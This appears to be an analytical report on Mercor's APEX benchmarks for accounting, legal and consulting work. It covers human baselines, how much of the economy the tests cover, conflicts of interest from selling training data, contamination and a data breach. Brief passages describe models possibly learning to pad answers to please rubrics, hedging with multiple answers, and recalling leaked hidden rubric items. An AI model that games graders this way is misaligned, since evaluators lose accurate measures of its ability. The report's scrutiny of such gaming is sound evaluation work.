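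Mercor calls the participants junior accountants, but they were all licensed and averaged about five and a half years of experience, so inexperience doesn't explain much of the result. The tasks explain more, because Mercor's experts had originally written them to defeat AI models. The tasks had hidden requirements that built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to consult and knew nothing about the company beyond what was in its files. The experts had predicted that a junior accountant would score 30 percent and a mid-level one 55 percent.

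The gap is too large to be explained by chance, even with only twelve people and four tasks. Claude Opus 5 is better and far faster than these accountants at this kind of work, which involves searching through files and following detailed instructions. Barton puts its cost at $0.21 per criterion met, against $10.35 for the accountants, although paying someone to check the model's work would narrow the difference.

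Models do worse on the full benchmark, which Mercor has since cut to 100 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon had the top score in November, meeting 71.5 percent of criteria, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. An accountant working alone would probably score below 37 percent on the unsimplified tasks, and Barton notes that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build. A model that scores 71.5 percent may therefore do far better than most accountants could, but still not well enough for a company to use its work unchecked.

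### How much of a job do the tests cover?

Most occupations have no suitable test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks, including Mercor's own, with a US government database of occupations and their tasks. A language model matched each test prompt to the tasks it resembled. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five matching prompts, and the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks in total. Covered occupations average between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks.

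Coverage is best in computing, where 29 of 36 occupations have at least some, compared with 12 of 89 in health care. The tests cover lawyers' work well but include little of what legal secretaries do. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The true figure is probably lower, because the list of 29 tests is incomplete and leaves out those that models have already mastered.

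APEX-Agents leaves out much of the work even in the jobs it covers. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47 percent of their time on the core work of their profession. Meetings took 14 percent, other communication another 14, and administration about 10. Each task also has a clear request and a single delivery, whereas a real client may change the request halfway through. Brand and Burnham expected agents that score highly to change these jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results.

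Scores also drop when the agent has to produce a finished document. In version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, 206 of the 240 tasks need only a text answer. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark of 1,749 tasks that grades completed memos, contracts and filings, also by Pass@1. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score in Mercor's run of that benchmark, at 27.4 percent, but scores 82.4 on APEX-Agents.

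## Does selling training data make the tests less trustworthy?

Mercor earns most of its money from the companies whose models APEX ranks, and this could distort the tests in several ways. Mercor might favor its customers' models. Its experts might bring the same tastes to the training data and the tests. Customers can buy practice tasks that resemble the tests. Mercor also has a reason to make its tests hard, because a developer whose model falls short needs more data.

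### Would Mercor favor its customers?

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 post on the blog of the leading machine-learning conference ICLR, criticizes training-data firms that run private leaderboards. Its main example is Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. A firm in that position has a reason to design tests that favor its customers. The post proposes that such firms disclose these conflicts in a "Financial Incentive Statement."

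Mercor's incentive to favor any one customer is weaker than it may seem, because its biggest customers compete with one another. Moving Google up the ranking moves OpenAI and Anthropic down. Mercor would be more tempted to favor its customers as a group over companies that buy nothing. An outsider could look for this by comparing how the two groups rank on APEX with how they rank on tests whose makers sell no training data, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

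The limited evidence from the published scores doesn't point to favoritism. Meta paused its work with Mercor in the spring, but in November its Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest on APEX-1 among models from outside Google. Nvidia, now a customer, ranked near the bottom of the first leaderboard. When Artificial Analysis reran the agent test, its score for Gemini 3.5 Flash was close to Mercor's. But a bias of 2 or 3 points would be hard to detect and could change the order of the top three on the agent test.

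Mercor could easily disclose its commercial interests. *IBIB* (2026), a test of business AI systems, comes from employees of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They disclose that interest, leave out the company's internal results, and acknowledge that readers cannot check a private test set. Mercor's methodology page gives the source, number of runs and scoring method for each test, but does not show which of the ranked developers are customers.

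### Shared experts, shared taste

Mercor recruits from the same network of professionals for its training data and its tests. Suppose its lawyers like memos that list every minor exception. Models trained on their data will learn to write that way, and the lawyers' rubrics may reward it. Those models would then gain points on APEX that another firm's lawyers might not give them, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

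*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulates this problem. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the experts at two rival data firms. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and a separate model was trained on each set of answers. The two trained models then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the better answer to every query.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
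|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The post measures self-bias by taking the extra wins a model gets from its own firm's judge and dividing them by its wins from both judges:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314) ÷ (407 + 314) = 12.9%

Claude: (489 − 396) ÷ (489 + 396) = 10.5%

Both results come from the same gap of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals, so the post is wrong to read the difference between them as a sign that the judges differ. The design also can't show which judge was biased. If the two trained models were equally good, all the bias was Claude's, but if the Claude-trained model was better, GPT-4o may have favored the GPT-4o-trained model.

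The simulation makes the worry plausible, but 12.9 percent is not an estimate of the bias in APEX. The simulation used language models in place of people, and one model's preferences are probably more uniform than those of a hundred professionals. The judges also picked the answer they preferred overall, which leaves more room for style to affect the result than scoring with a rubric does.

A direct test would be to have professionals with no ties to Mercor write a second set of rubrics for the same tasks. If models trained on Mercor's data lost more points than other models under the new rubrics, the likely cause would be that Mercor's data and its original rubrics reflect the same taste. Nobody appears to have tried this either.

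### Practice tasks for sale

Mercor sells training tasks under the benchmark's name. Its catalog, *Off-the-shelf data*, lists 2,620 "APEX Agents" tasks that developers can license, almost eleven times as many as the current test contains. Of these, 830 are in finance, 590 in consulting and 530 in law. The catalog also offers sets named after other organizations' tests, including GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam.

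Competitors do much the same. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers a dataset called "GDPval-Verified" and another named after Toolathlon, a test of how well agents use software tools. Selected AI labs can train on Surge AI's data first and pay only if it improves the metrics they care about. Toloka, another data firm, lists "related benchmarks" beside each dataset in *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game*. It lists GDPval and APEX-Agents beside a set of over 200 office tasks, each representing four to eight hours of an analyst's work.

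A developer can therefore buy practice tasks for Mercor's test from one of Mercor's competitors, and could still do so if Mercor stopped selling them. But Mercor writes the test, so it knows better than anyone what earns points under the rubrics. It can also sell more practice tasks as the test becomes better known.

A model trained on good legal tasks may be better at law as a result, so buying training data isn't cheating in itself. But the test becomes less trustworthy if the training raises the model's score by more than it improves the model's ability.

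### Three training runs

Mercor has published results from three rounds of training on such tasks. All used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely.

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a January 2026 run in which Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models, trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks set in 50 worlds. Before training, GLM 4.6 passed 3.8 percent of APEX-Agents tasks. Its score nearly doubled overall and tripled in corporate law. In absolute terms the gain was modest, from about 18 of the 480 tasks to fewer than 37.

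In February, Applied Compute trained the newer GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. The trained model rose from 17th to 4th place by average score and took first place in corporate law with a Pass@1 of 26.6 percent, according to Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*. It ran code in 98 percent of its attempts, up from 19 percent before the training, and finished in 43 steps on average, down from 72.

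In the largest run, in September, Mercor and the developers of SkyRL, a free training program, used 1,928 tasks from the catalog to raise Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B from 16.1 to 27.3 percent on the 480 original tasks. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that single runs of the test usually vary by 1 to 3 points, so chance can't explain the 11-point gain.

A gain of that size matters for the leaderboard, where only a few points separate the top models. Mercor advertises its catalog as "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs", without naming the labs or the datasets. If those datasets include the APEX-Agents tasks, the ranking of the top models may depend partly on how many tasks each lab bought. The leading models would probably gain less from such training than Qwen did, because they already pass most of the tasks.

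### Did the models get better at the work?

Mercor says that none of the training tasks or worlds appear in the benchmark. That rules out exact copies of test tasks in the training data, but a training task can be worded differently and still reveal a test answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded versions of half of a test's questions. Scores on the other half, which was not used in training, rose by up to 22 points, while scores on related tests mostly stayed the same.

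Mercor says its training tasks have the "same shape" as the benchmark, but there is no evidence that they are reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found little or no gain from training on texts that merely resembled the test questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because for the reasoning test where they report this most clearly, even the closest texts they could find weren't much like the questions. Mercor's tasks, by contrast, are designed to share the benchmark's format, software and kind of rubric. Outsiders can't check for near-copies, because Mercor sells the training tasks without publishing them.

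Mercor has released the agent test, September's training script, the finished models and records of their attempts. Outsiders can therefore retest those models, but they can't repeat the training without buying the data.

The best reply to this worry is evidence that the gains carry over to other tests. In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested February's model on three of them, and it gained 7.7 points on GDPval, 8.0 on Toolathlon and 5.7 on APEX-1, the test without tools. Surge AI has argued that outside tests like these are the ones that count, because a model can learn to exploit quirks in its training data, and tasks from the same source share those quirks. When Surge trained a Qwen model on its own tasks, the model's score rose 17.3 points on held-out tasks from the same collection, but only 3.5 to 9.6 points on outside tests.

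The GDPval result is the weakest of Mercor's three. It comes from a single run, and Robinson doesn't say whether human experts or an AI judge graded it. Robinson places the trained model fifth on OpenAI's official leaderboard, but that comparison is unreliable if the graders differed. The Toolathlon result comes from three runs and the APEX-1 result from eight runs per task, so chance is less of a concern. Mercor itself reported all three results, and the model was trained on Mercor's own product.

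The APEX-1 gains were concentrated in medicine and law, and the finance score fell slightly, even though the training covered finance and not medicine. Robinson attributes this to the model learning better habits, such as keeping details. In one medical task, GLM-4.7 recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies, while the trained model included them and earned full marks.

A doctor would probably prefer the more detailed answer. But a model could learn that rubrics reward detail and add it in any field. February's model wrote final answers about three times as long as GLM-4.7's on the agent test, which didn't penalize wrong statements at the time. Foody and colleagues denied that the model was listing many possible answers in the hope that one was right, partly because GLM-4.7 often replied only that it couldn't find the files. Those short replies explain some of the difference in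 length. Mercor could help settle whether the model was hedging by running it on version 1.1, which gives hedged answers zero.

However, rubric style can't explain all of the improvement. The September models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work that programs grade by checking the result, and they kept most of their gain on APEX-Agents when run with very different agent software. They evidently learned something about working through long tasks.

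None of the experiments shows that the gains depended on data formatted like APEX. To test that, Mercor would have to train the same model on an equal number of good professional tasks in another format. In January it compared training against carefully written prompts, which shows only that training did more than instructions. In September it concluded that data mattered more than the choice of training method, because the best change of method added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But the first figure is the difference between two training methods, and the second is the difference between training and no training, so neither shows how well other data would have worked.

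The software that runs an agent can also make a large difference to its score. Before the September training, Mercor fixed faults in this software, and a smaller Qwen model's average score rose from 22.7 to 28.7 percent without any training. In February, the trained and untrained models ran in different software. Foody and colleagues write that the untrained model ran in the version that often raises scores, which would make the true gain larger than reported, but they don't report results for both models in the same software.

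Mercor could correct its leaderboard for differences in how much practice models have had. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a method called train-before-test, in which every model is trained on the kind of task in the test before the comparison. If Mercor gave several open models the same training and their order changed, that would mean the original ranking had partly measured familiarity with the tasks. Mercor couldn't do this with closed models unless their developers cooperated.

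### What Mercor gains from a hard test

Low scores on a test are good advertising for a company that sells training data to improve them. Mercor's untested claim at the launch that models fell well short of experts is what one would expect from such a company. Knowing how the test's maker chose the tasks and how well people do on them would help distinguish a sales pitch from a genuinely difficult test.

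The record is clearest for APEX-Accounting. Mercor picked worlds that three leading models handled badly, and licensed accountants struggled even with simplified tasks. A low score on that test is therefore poor evidence that a model performs worse than an accountant. To its credit, Mercor published the human results, although they undercut the message of its launch.

Firms also have ordinary reasons to make tasks hard. A test that every model passes can't rank them, and reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Toloka sells a set of terminal tasks that a leading model solves between one and five times in eight attempts. Tasks can also be too hard to sell as training data. In Surge AI's experiment, only 16.8 percent of the training tasks produced any reward in four attempts under pass-or-fail grading, so the company switched to partial credit.

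Choosing tasks that particular models fail can distort the ranking as well as lower the scores. On its methodology page, Mercor warns of this in HealthBench Professional, a medical test whose examples OpenAI selected to be hard for its own models. The same caution applies to how APEX-Accounting ranks the three models that Mercor used to choose its worlds.

Rising scores are good for Mercor too, because they suggest that training data works. The ideal test for Mercor would be one that models fail at first and then steadily improve on. APEX-Agents fits that description, but any good test would fit it in a year of rapid progress.

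### Are other tests cleaner?

AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest when they test their own models. OpenAI handled it well in GDPval by reporting that a competitor's model had done best. But a company can still choose which tests to build and when to publish them.

University tests avoid both conflicts in principle, but professional tasks are expensive to create, and data firms have the money and the experts. The University of California, Berkeley, leads one such university test, Agents' Last Exam, which has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, based on projects that professionals had already completed (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders submitted 960 of the tasks, and the organizers commissioned the other 530. They published only 150, to make it harder for developers to train on the test.

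Snorkel AI sells "expert-curated datasets for frontier AI", and two of its researchers, Amanda Dsouza and Vincent Sunn Chen, are on the organization and execution team for the Agents’ Last Exam paper. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026) says the company also supports the test through its grants program, but gives no amount. Snorkel AI also supports Terminal-Bench with grants, tasks and data.

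Snorkel AI has a smaller role in this exam than Mercor has in APEX. Its two researchers are part of a team of more than thirty led by Berkeley. Code grades the work, which leaves less room for a data firm's preferences to affect the scores. But Snorkel features the exam on its website and, like Mercor, benefits when a test creates demand for data about professional work.

### What makes customers leave

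Customers of training-data firms react to conflicts of interest, at least when their own secrets are at risk. Scale AI reportedly lost some customers after Meta bought almost half of it in 2025. A developer's orders for training data reveal what its models are bad at and how it plans to improve them, so buying from a supplier partly owned by a rival could expose that information. Nvidia's investment in Mercor raises the same concern to a much smaller degree, because the whole November round came to less than 4 percent of Mercor's valuation.

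Mercor's data breach in March 2026 had a similar effect. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services, and Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects as it investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In July, Dina still listed Mercor's other main customers.

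Both episodes suggest that customers punish a supplier that might expose their secrets. They are weaker evidence that customers would punish a supplier for an unfair leaderboard, because that would do the most harm to companies that aren't customers and to readers who pay nothing.

The breach also raised the possibility that the secret APEX tasks had leaked. The Next Web lists source code, a user database, interview videos and identity documents among the stolen files, but no test tasks. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, wrote soon afterward that it was unclear how much of the experts' training data the hackers had. So the APEX-1 tasks are not known to have leaked, but there is no public proof that they are safe. The breach could not have exposed the agent test's tasks, because Mercor had already published them in January.

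The scores since then make it unlikely that the leading developers trained on stolen APEX-1 tasks. A model that had seen the rubrics could probably score close to 100 percent, but the best scores are still well below that, and the top score in law has barely risen. Researchers could also check whether a model knows things that only the hidden rubrics contain. For example, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked but the instructions never mentioned.
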